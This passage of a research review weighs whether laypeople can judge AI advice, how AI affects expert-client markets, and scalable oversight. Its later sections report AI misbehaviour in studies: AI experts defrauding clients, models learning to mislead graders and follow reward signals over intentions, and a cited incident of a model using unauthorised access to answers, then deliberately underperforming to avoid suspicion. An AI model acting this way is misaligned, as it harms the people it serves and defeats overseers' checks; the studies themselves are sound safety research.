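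Another comparison in the same paper is better evidence that people can't judge such advice. Twenty-nine participants tried one adviser that used their stated needs and another that ignored them. When the first adviser had recorded those needs correctly, the rankings agreed fairly well with the expert's (0.48), compared with 0.11 for the adviser that ignored them. When it had recorded them wrongly, the rankings ran against the expert's (−0.23). Yet participants rated both advisers almost equally for understanding their needs, at 5.72 for the one that used them and 5.76 for the one that didn't. The adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now well outdated. A better model would probably give better advice, but it wouldn't improve people's ability to judge that advice.

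### Trust by subject and experience

People express more caution about chatbots in general than they do when rating unlabelled answers. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how much they trusted chatbots to give accurate information on six subjects.

| Subject | Trust at least somewhat | Trust very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
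| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every subject in the survey, which didn't ask about finance, more people trusted experts than chatbots. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the subject. Regular users may have learned that the answers are usually good, or people who already trusted chatbots may use them more. The survey can't separate these explanations. The survey probably overstates the public's trust, because 93% of its respondents, who came from an online research panel, had used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts cite another 2026 survey in which only 58% of the British public had.

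Laypeople's trust in AI advice hardly varies by subject, except for relationships, but accuracy can vary a great deal within a single subject. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) correctly answered all 20 problems on how contracts are formed, but only seven of the ten on remedies that a 2018 amendment had changed. Meta AI correctly answered 16 of the 20 and five of the ten. A client who trusts chatbots "somewhat" on legal matters would be too sceptical of answers about the old rules and perhaps too trusting of answers about the new ones, and may not know which rules apply.

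### Judging one's own work with AI

People can also overestimate how well they have done with a chatbot's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT, then estimate their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises this experiment and a second with 452 people, reports that AI raised scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four.

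Without AI, weak performers usually overestimate themselves most (the Dunning-Kruger effect). With AI, this difference between weak and strong performers largely disappeared, perhaps because everyone was relying on the same tool, so scores depended less on individual skill. According to a commentary from WBUR (2026), people with more technical knowledge of AI tended to be more confident and to judge their own performance less accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise.

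People overestimate themselves without AI too, so AI can't explain the whole four-point overestimate. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a larger experiment, found no overestimate. In it, 704 people predicted their scores on a final six-question test after working with or without AI. Every group predicted too low, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with AI alone, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The findings may conflict because predicting a test score is a different task from rating work already done with AI available. A chatbot can make a finished answer look excellent, while an upcoming test reminds people of what they don't know. Most clients, like Fernandes and colleagues' participants, are judging finished work, such as a letter or plan, with no test ahead.

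Longer use may not correct these errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three rounds of problem-solving. As they used AI more, they became less confident that they could verify its answers, perhaps rightly, but they kept relying on them. The gap between their perceived and actual performance also widened, particularly on complex problems.

### Telling users when the model is unsure

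Models have some information about which of their answers are doubtful, so one remedy is to have them express that doubt. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected people's confidence. But the researchers used all three phrases on answers of every kind, so "I am not sure" also made people doubt correct answers. A company that added the phrase to every answer would reduce overreliance partly by increasing underreliance, and its users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

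Matching the chatbot's wording to the model's own probability worked better. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The benefit could be larger in regular use, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot with reliable wording and so had no chance to learn to rely on it.

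Even then, people's own answers to the exam questions became no more accurate. Across the exam experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, whereas the model's had been right in 39% of those cases. A layperson can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Outside the laboratory, though, a patient can ask a doctor about a doubtful answer, which the participants couldn't do.

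Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. It marks 200 answers as uncertain, and 60 of these are wrong, which makes the marks about as informative as the probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study. A marked answer is then wrong 30% of the time and an unmarked one 5% of the time. A layperson who rejects every marked answer avoids 60 errors but also discards 140 right answers. Checking the marked answers instead means looking up only a fifth of the total, and could catch 60 of the 100 errors without losing any right answers. This only helps if the person has something to check against or someone to ask.

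Ordinary hedging is a poor guide to whether AI advice is accurate. One HealthTap patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might help but was "not guaranteed". The doctor who answered said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3's responsible-sounding caution was about how well the operation would work and gave no hint that it was the wrong operation.

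### Confidence scores and other models

A numerical confidence rating helps only if it varies with accuracy, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. John and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each legal answer from 1 to 10.

| | Wrong answers, out of 60 | Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | Average confidence, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 9.4 |
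| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 9.1 |

Meta AI rated its confidence at 90% or higher for every answer it got wrong. The instructions to answer like a judge of India's Supreme Court and give a definitive verdict may have encouraged this. Still, a client who asks a chatbot how sure it is will get this kind of rating, which the model writes as part of its answer. Steyvers and colleagues instead used the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary users can't see.

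Showing people better numbers might not be enough either. In Cohen and colleagues' small experiment with LSAT questions, people who saw the AI's probability for each option did no better than those who saw only its answer.

Anyone can check a chatbot's answer by asking a second chatbot. Suppose two models each answer 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and half of each model's 50 errors are shared with the other. They will disagree on 50 questions, and the user's usual model will be wrong on 25 of these and right on 25. Disagreement would therefore expose half of that model's errors and cast doubt on only one right answer for each error exposed. With a model this accurate, two-sided explanations cast doubt on far more right answers for each error they expose.

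These figures are invented, and the benefit shrinks as the models make more of the same errors. If they made all the same errors, their answers would never differ and the user would learn nothing from comparing them. Advice on a lease or an illness is also rarely a yes or a no, so a layperson may not notice that two long answers conflict, or may mistake a difference in wording for a conflict. Lukassen and colleagues list dissenting explanations among the remedies worth testing for narratives like theirs. A useful trial would show people two models' answers, let them consult an expert when they wanted to, and count both the errors they caught and the right answers they took to the expert needlessly.

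### Feedback on past errors

People might judge AI advice better if they knew how often they had been wrong themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial that gave people this feedback, in a study of 249 participants who solved logic problems with an AI's advice. The tutorial seems to have helped people who had overrated themselves judge their performance more accurately. But it may also have led some to think they were better than the AI, which would make them reject good advice. Learning about their own mistakes helps people rely on AI appropriately only if they also learn how often the AI is right on the same problems.

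*Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback on how well people monitored their own performance. The feedback did not significantly change how accurately people predicted their test scores or how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People were already fairly good at separating right from wrong answers, with an average AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. Both are well above the roughly 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found for judging a model's answers, though the tasks differed and the 0.75 and 0.70 averages leave out people who got everything right or everything wrong.

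Seeing the AI fail may do more to make people check its answers. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about invented court cases. Students who had come across several rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who reported none. Encountering fakes may teach people to check, but it is equally possible that people who check more find more fakes, and that some of the students who reported none had missed them.

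## Whether an informed client gets a better deal from the expert

A patient who correctly judges a chatbot's advice still needs a dentist for treatment, and the dentist may earn more by recommending the wrong treatment. The Economist's claim that chatbots will end the "rip-off economy" therefore depends on how experts respond to better-informed clients. Experts might cheat less, or they might work out what the client knows and charge accordingly. Economists tested how experts respond in the computer repair market, several years before people could describe a fault to a chatbot.

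### Telling a repair shop what the internet suggests

For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules in each, as can happen when someone drops a laptop. The screen then stays black and the machine beeps. A repairer who opens it sees the fault at once and fixes it by pushing the modules back in, with no new parts. A customer who looks up the beeps online learns only that the most likely cause is the memory and the second most likely is the main board, which costs more to repair.

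The researchers took the laptops to repair shops in five German cities in 2015 and 2016. They emailed each shop before the visit and randomly varied the email's content. The table covers the 117 shops that did the work.

| What the email added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38.21 |
| A guess that the memory was at fault (correct) | €44.85 |
| A request to ask before spending more than €50 | €47.09 |
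| A guess that the main board was at fault (wrong) | €84.50, or €67.10 without one bill of €450 |
| A request to ask before spending more than €200 | €86.86 |

There was no sign of a discount for the correct guess. The price was €7 higher than when the customer offered no guess, but that difference could easily be chance. The wrong guess added about €29, even with the €450 bill excluded. Shops claimed to have done work that wasn't needed in 10 of the 46 cases where the email suggested an expensive fault or allowed a high price, compared with 5 of the other 71. Extra labour is unlikely to explain the higher charges, because 26 of 30 repairers in a later survey thought a wrong guess would probably or certainly not lengthen the job.

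A customer with a diagnosis from the internet doesn't know whether it is right. If a share $q$ of such diagnoses are right, mentioning one adds on average

$$6.64\,q + 28.89\,(1-q)$$

euros to the bill, leaving out the €450 outlier. That is about €18 if half the diagnoses are right and €8 if 95% are. A good chatbot would shrink the loss, but on these figures even a perfect diagnosis would not have made the repair cheaper than saying nothing.

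Reseating the modules takes no time beyond the diagnosis, so a fair price was roughly the usual diagnosis fee, which averaged €36.47. Of the shops that received no extra information, 42% charged more than that, so clients could have saved money. Kerschbamer and colleagues suspect that the correct guess was too vague to prevent overcharging, since a shop could still claim that a module was broken. A chatbot could be more specific, for example by suggesting that the fall had loosened the modules and that the shop should try reseating them before replacing anything. That would give a dishonest repairer less opportunity to overcharge, but nobody has tested it in this experiment's setting.

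Telling the expert about a second opinion hasn't worked well either. In an experiment that Kerschbamer and colleagues describe, a patient told some dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists gave free advice. Overtreatment fell slightly, but not significantly. In another German study of computer repairs, customers who mentioned that they had visited a different shop paid no less.

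Online ratings were more useful. In 2017 the researchers took laptops with the same fault to the 58 shops in Berlin that had at least three reviews on Yelp and Google. The better-rated half charged €43.48 on average and the worse-rated half €59.52, a difference that was only just statistically significant. This is surprising for a credence good. Reviewers wrote mostly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, but shops that did well on both also tended to charge less.

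The researchers could not assign ratings at random, so something else about the better-rated shops may explain their prices. This matters little to a customer choosing a shop, because the ratings only need to predict the price. Fake reviews are a bigger problem. Yelp separates the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable, and positive ratings in the less reliable group were associated with higher prices. A chatbot might therefore save a customer more by finding a shop with trustworthy reviews than by diagnosing the laptop.

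### How much cheating a client has to catch

The customers in the repair experiment revealed what they knew at the start. A client can instead wait for the expert's proposal, show it to a chatbot, and reject it if it looks wrong. Whether this would deter cheating depends on how often the client catches it.

The following illustration uses treatment costs from Erlei's experiments and an assumed price. A client needs a full treatment, which costs the expert 6, and the price is 8. An honest expert earns 2. A dishonest one plans a cheap treatment that costs 2, charges 8 for it, and earns 6. If the client refuses, the expert earns nothing and loses nothing. Let $r$ be the share of honest proposals that clients accept and $w$ the share of dishonest ones. Cheating stops paying when

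$$6w < 2r.$$

Suppose clients wrongly refuse 10% of honest proposals, so that honesty earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ on average. Cheating must then earn less than 1.8 on average, so clients must catch more than 70% of the frauds.

Laypeople have mostly judged AI advice far less well than this. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, participants kept roughly 69% of a chatbot's correct suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones. If clients judged experts' proposals as badly, an expert would earn about 3.4 on average by cheating and 1.4 by being honest.

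However, clients can deter fraud without understanding the proposal. A client who simply obeys a chatbot that flags 70% of frauds and 10% of honest proposals puts as much pressure on the expert as one who can check the proposal personally. But the chatbot needs the facts. If it hasn't seen the X-ray, for example, it probably can't flag 70% of needless fillings.

Penalties also greatly reduce the share of frauds a client needs to catch. If the expert loses another 6 for each fraud caught, through a fine or lost customers, the client in the illustration needs to catch only 35%. A complaint to a licensing body may therefore deter the next fraud more than a silent refusal would.

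The illustration assumes that clients always check. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models clients who check only if it seems worthwhile. A single expert posts prices and recommends a treatment, and the client can then pay for information about the problem. When checking has a moderate cost, some cheating always remains, because if the expert were known to be honest, clients would have no reason to pay for a check, and cheating would become profitable again.

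In the model, the client gains nothing from the market if checking is prohibitively expensive. If checking has a moderate cost, the expert has to lower the price of the expensive treatment to make checking worth the client's while, and the client keeps the saving. If checking is free, the client will check whatever the treatment's price, so the expert can charge its full value. Kim concludes that AI tools help clients by making checks cheaper, but that free checks would leave them with nothing again.

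The warning about free checks depends heavily on there being only one expert, as in a village with one dentist. A driver with three garages nearby who could check every proposal for free could choose the cheapest honest proposal. For most clients, reading a chatbot's answer and finding another expert will also still take some effort.

### Experiments with AI as the expert

Erlei tested how people fare when the expert is an AI. In each market, four clients each had a big or a small problem. Both were equally likely, and the clients didn't know which they had. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the client. The clients saw the prices of four experts, then either approached one or stayed out, which earned them 1.6. In the basic version, experts could provide either treatment and charge either price, so they could undertreat, overtreat or overcharge.

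When the experts were human, 66% of clients approached one. When the experts were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to maximise their owners' earnings, only 44% to 50% did. Staying out was the better choice, because the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. The four clients in a market earned a combined 7.4 with human experts. With AI experts they earned between −0.8 and 3.6, depending on what data the model had seen, and would have earned 6.4 if all had stayed out. Most human experts were honest, but about 30% intended to defraud at least one client.

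The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, which was told to care only about money when the human experts were not. But the model still often chose to cheat in simulations that gave it no objective. A legal duty to solve the client's problem made more difference than whether the expert was human or AI. Under that duty, about 78% of clients approached an expert of either type, and total earnings were equally high.

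In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. Most handed them over, and many set the AI to maximise their own earnings, while others set it to maximise the combined earnings of expert and client. When clients couldn't see the objective, the market produced 52% of the earnings possible. When they could see it, the figure rose to 74%, and the average client earned 2.9 instead of 1.7. The share of clients who picked an expert whose AI was set to maximise the expert's own earnings fell from 53% to 11%.

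Clients also benefited from disclosure when every AI was selfish. Fewer approached an expert, and the average client's earnings rose from 1.2 to 2.1. These clients had learned only the seller's motive, which is much easier for a layperson to use than a diagnosis of their problem.

The gain depends on the disclosure being true. Erlei guaranteed this in the experiment, but a real clinic could advertise one set of instructions and run its chatbot on another. The human experts also chose their objectives without knowing that clients might see them, so the experiment doesn't show how sellers would behave under a disclosure rule. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

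*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.1 to play both experts and clients. When each market ran only once, trade mostly broke down unless experts had to solve the client's problem or were told to maximise combined earnings. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most AI clients took part, but experts who weren't told to care about clients kept cheating. Letting clients recognise individual experts and remember their past behaviour had no consistent effect on total earnings.

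The AI clients looked mainly at how low the prices were and overlooked the incentives those prices gave the expert. Suppose a client can see which treatment they receive and pays the price for that one. An expert who charges 7 for the full treatment and 3 for the cheap one makes a profit of 1 either way, so has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. If the expert charges 4 for the cheap one instead, the profit on it rises to 2, and the expert gains by giving it to everybody. A chatbot that advised clients only to look for low prices would miss this incentive, though a person could ask it directly which treatment earns the seller more.

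These experiments put AI mainly on the seller's side or on both sides. Experiments that give a human client an AI adviser in a credence-goods market are hard to find and may not exist yet. People in the Columbia University work on used cars and rents had AI help with negotiating, but both sides can see the price in an agreed rent. Erlei cites a laboratory study in which better information for clients raised total welfare but left high-risk clients worse off. A direct test would give a random half of clients a chatbot, let all clients see the expert's proposal before deciding, and record what they paid and whether they got the treatment they needed.

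### AI summaries and fraud warnings for investors

*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that offered investors AI help before they questioned company managers, who knew more than they did. Chinese listed companies hold online briefings after publishing their annual reports, which average about 200 pages. Anyone who registers can type a question to the managers, and most participants are individuals investing their own money. The researchers added a link to a five-point AI summary of the report for 762 randomly chosen companies, but not for 343 others.

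The researchers estimate that companies with a summary received 46% more questions. The raw averages were 19.86 questions with a summary and 14.27 without, a 39% difference. The questions were also more likely to concern a topic in the summary (57% against 50%), especially those from investors who had asked nothing the year before. More experienced investors moved on to topics the summary left out. The managers' answers were longer and contained more figures and evidence.

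This is good evidence that a summary helps people take part, but it is less clear what they gained. The summaries also increased trading, which may have helped or hurt the people who traded. The draft's main results don't show whether they made better investments. Managers' answers improved even on questions unrelated to the summaries, so they may have been responding to a more active audience. Investors who get a fuller answer about a company's debts also still have to judge whether it is reassuring.

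An earlier paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), made a stronger claim for AI summaries. It reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents were far shorter than the originals and explained the stock market's reaction better. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025 because a co-author could not replicate the key results. The withdrawal doesn't affect the Chinese experiment, which measured something else, but it removes what looked like direct evidence that AI can pick out the information that matters to investors.

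Chatbots seem better at recognising outright fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) had seven models advise on 12 investments in 3,360 conversations, and asked 1,201 people to play the same adviser. The investments included sound ones, risky ones and frauds, such as schemes promising impossible returns.

| Share who endorsed the investment | People | AI models |
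|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 13–14% | 0% |
| Medium-risk investments | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Sound, low-risk funds | 78.3% | 44.1% |

The models never endorsed a fraud in their first answer, even when the investor sounded keen. When the investor pushed back, people dropped their warnings in 16% to 26% of cases, while the models did so in at most 8%. GPT-4o mini's warnings became much weaker under this pressure, but Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger.

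The models' warnings distinguished frauds from sound funds better than their endorsements did. People endorsed sound funds at a rate about 65 percentage points higher than frauds. For the models the gap was 44 points, because they so often declined to endorse a sound fund. But their warnings, on a scale from 0 to 5, averaged about 4.6 for frauds and close to zero for sound funds, so an investor who paid attention to the strength of the warning would have learned a great deal.

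The human advisers were laypeople, so the study shows that a chatbot gives better warnings than a friend would, but not how it compares with a professional. It also measured the advice, not whether investors followed it. Even so, this is one of the more promising uses of AI against dishonest sellers, because the sales pitch often contains evidence of dishonesty. A promise of 40% a year with no risk is suspicious whatever the fund holds, and the investor can paste it into a chatbot, whereas a dentist's pitch for an unnecessary filling contains no such clue.

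### Feeling prepared for a doctor's visit

About one in four American adults uses AI for health advice, and roughly six in ten of those do so before seeing a doctor, according to polling cited in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Preparing this way could help even if the doctor has no interest in overtreating, because a short appointment goes better when the patient remembers the important symptoms and asks the important questions.

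The Google researchers tested two chatbots, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 802 American adults who said they wanted to prepare for a visit. One chatbot had only brief instructions. The other was set up to ask patients about their situation, describe what would probably happen, answer questions and draw up a list of topics to raise, in that order.

| | Basic chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|
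| Felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Doctors rated the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Raised the prepared topics at the visit | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 71.7% (33 of 46) |

Patients felt better prepared with the structured chatbot, and doctors who reviewed the conversations without knowing the study's design thought it covered more. Because every patient had a chatbot, these results show the value of the structure, not of using AI. A printed list of questions might have worked as well as either chatbot.

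There is little evidence about the visit itself. Two weeks later, only 59 of those who answered a follow-up survey had seen a doctor, and the two groups raised their prepared topics about equally often. One of the groups had 13 people, so the study could have missed a substantial difference. It also didn't record whether anyone got a better diagnosis or avoided an unnecessary test.

Patients' ratings of their preparation did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. A patient can therefore feel ready without having had good help from the chatbot. Tan and colleagues interpret the two kinds of rating as complementary, which is reasonable because confidence has some value in itself. A nervous patient who dares to ask a question may learn something important. But feeling ready is poor evidence that the appointment will go better.

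In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks about their use of language models. The patients used them to make sense of medical terms, to communicate with clinicians, and sometimes to negotiate decisions about their care. The diaries show that patients bring AI advice to consultations and feel more able to challenge a doctor, but they can't show whether the decisions improved. A patient who talks a doctor out of a necessary scan may describe the experience in the same way as one who avoids a needless scan.

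### Chatbots that favour certain sellers

A client who brings a chatbot's advice to a sale also brings any biases in that advice. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

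People with a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The steering version raised spending the most, by over €1 on average on purchases capped at €15. The items they bought had about the same Amazon ratings as everyone else's. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, so the chatbots may have found slightly better shirts, but there was no clear sign that they did.

One cause was that the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more, while Amazon's search tends to put bestsellers first. The steering version also used slightly warmer language, such as calling a better T-shirt an investment. Chatbot users spent more than people who searched, even though they reported less trust, so general suspicion of AI evidently doesn't protect shoppers who can't tell which suggestions to distrust.

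A patient would be far less likely to notice a chatbot favouring an expensive brand of dental implant than a shopper would be to notice it favouring an expensive T-shirt. The risk will grow if chatbot companies earn money from the sellers they recommend, and Zac and Gal report that some are already experimenting with advertisements in their results. They also found that a neutral language model could identify manipulative wording with moderate accuracy. A second chatbot from a company with no stake in the sale might therefore detect some attempts to steer the patient, though it wouldn't detect that the first had left out a good product.

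### When only some clients use AI well

Clients who check can protect those who don't, provided that the expert can't tell them apart. Return to the expert who earns 2 from honest work and 6 from fraud, and suppose that a share $s$ of clients use AI so well that they catch every fraud, while still refusing 10% of honest proposals. The others accept everything. Cheating stops paying when

$$6(1-s) < 2(1-0.1s),$$

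which means that $s$ must be above about 69%. Beyond that point the expert is honest with everyone, and a patient who has never used a chatbot benefits as much as one who uses it expertly. Below it the expert keeps cheating. The skilled users refuse and go elsewhere, and the rest pay.

Experts can often tell how much a client knows, for example when a patient asks precise questions or mentions what a chatbot suggested. Kim cites earlier theoretical work in which experts cheat only the types of client they can profit from cheating. The repair experiment fits this, since shops charged more when the customer's email suggested an expensive fault, and shops with bad ratings did so most. If experts become honest only with clients who seem informed, other clients gain nothing and may even pay more, as dishonest experts try to recover lost income.

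The quality of the AI can also affect the deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold second-hand belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku when buying and got $2.68 more when selling, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

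In such a market, the side with better tools gains largely at the other's expense. A professional seller negotiates every day and has good reason to pay for the best model, while a client may use a free one a few times a year. Clients could then get worse deals even as their own tools improve. But buying expert services is more complicated than bargaining over a bike, and a client with a weak model can still get a second quote.

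People with the weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly balanced, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Anthropic also showed participants what they had bought and sold in all four versions and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku results. These participants could see the prices and knew their own belongings, while most patients know less than that about a filling.

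## Using AI help to let non-experts supervise AI

Many of the people who train chatbots are in a similar position to a patient who can't judge a dentist's advice. Late in a model's training, developers reward the kinds of answers that people or other AI models grade highly. This works well when the graders can tell good answers from bad ones. But a grader who knows less than the model about kidney disease or contract law has to rely on the same signs as the patient, such as whether the answer is clear and sounds confident.

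Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people could not judge unaided. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*, because "scalable" could also mean just checking more answers. Many of these methods give the supervisor help from another AI, much as a patient might ask a chatbot about their dentist's advice.

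Mistakes do more harm in training, though. A patient who accepts bad advice gets one needless filling, but a grader who accepts a bad answer makes the model slightly more likely to give similar answers to everyone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rejecting a right answer does less damage than accepting a wrong one, because it only fails to reward good work.

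### What a lay grader's approval rewards

If a company used people like the participants in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment as graders, and rewarded the model whenever they accepted an answer, the graders' acceptance rates would determine the model's rewards.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Extra approval for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
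| With a one-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |

If a share $a$ of the model's answers are right, and graders accept a share $r$ of right answers and $w$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{average approval} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w.$$

A model that gives bare answers and is right half the time gets 57.1% approval from these graders. Getting every answer right would raise its approval by 3.8 points, to 60.9%. Adding one-sided explanations without getting any more answers right would raise it by 9.6 points, to 66.7%, which is about two and a half times the gain from perfect accuracy.

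Training on these grades would still push the model towards accuracy on questions it can solve, because among explained answers, right ones get 16.6 points more approval than wrong ones. On questions it can't solve, the model could get more approval only by making wrong answers more convincing. If a writing style raised approval of wrong answers by more than 16.6 points, graders would approve them more often than right answers with ordinary explanations. Developers can average out graders' random mistakes by collecting more grades, but that wouldn't remove a preference the graders share for a certain style.

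The illustration is crude, because the rates come from small groups and developers also use expert graders and automatic tests, but the danger is real. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human approval can make people approve more of its wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a single AI arguing for an assigned answer as a stand-in for this kind of training, and found that its arguments did not make non-experts more accurate.

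Replacing the human graders with AI models doesn't remove the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as graders. They rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. They also rejected right answers about 11 points less often, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. As with many human readers, the explanations mostly made the models more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

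### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows its developers' intentions and one that follows the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task.

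Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, whichever side the leadership was on. In the version with the 9% result, the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, so keeping the promise also meant doing what the grader would reward, and the result may not reflect honesty. In 14 coding tests, later snapshots also tended to follow the grader's preferences, such as on programming style, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

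These were unfinished versions of a model that is now old, and safety training may reduce the tendency. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may be hard to remove, because training has nothing to penalise when a model correctly predicts what its grader wants. They also cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If the grader were a layperson who trusts fluent explanations, a model like this would have an incentive to write them whether or not its answer was right.

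### The sandwiching experiment

To test whether non-experts can supervise a model that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. Cotra (2021) proposed a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do but less than experts do, and the experts then score the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes Cotra's example, in which people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from GPT-3 without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

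Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic then ran a simplified version of the experiment. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI. Five answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams, and the other five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, and then another 100 without it. The researchers used published estimates of expert accuracy in place of actual experts.

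| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did much better than people alone or the assistant alone. But each column leaves out one of the five participants, who had done so well unaided that they hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone supervising a model that knows more than any person couldn't learn this way.

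The gain may also have required very little checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested that people may have answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. A rough calculation supports this. Each question had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others would score about 57% alone, as the participants did. If they copied the assistant whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57.2% of the time on those questions, they would score

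$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756,$$

or 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%.

This doesn't prove that they worked this way, since knowledge is rarely all or nothing and the assistant may have done worse on the questions people found hard. For the timed stories, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the actual score. Participants often asked the assistant for quotations and looked them up in the story, so some of the difference may come from this checking.

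It is sensible for people to answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest, but this strategy depends on their knowing things the model doesn't. As models improve, there are fewer such things. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, where few participants would have useful knowledge. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by copying its answers.

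### Skilled non-experts with the whole web

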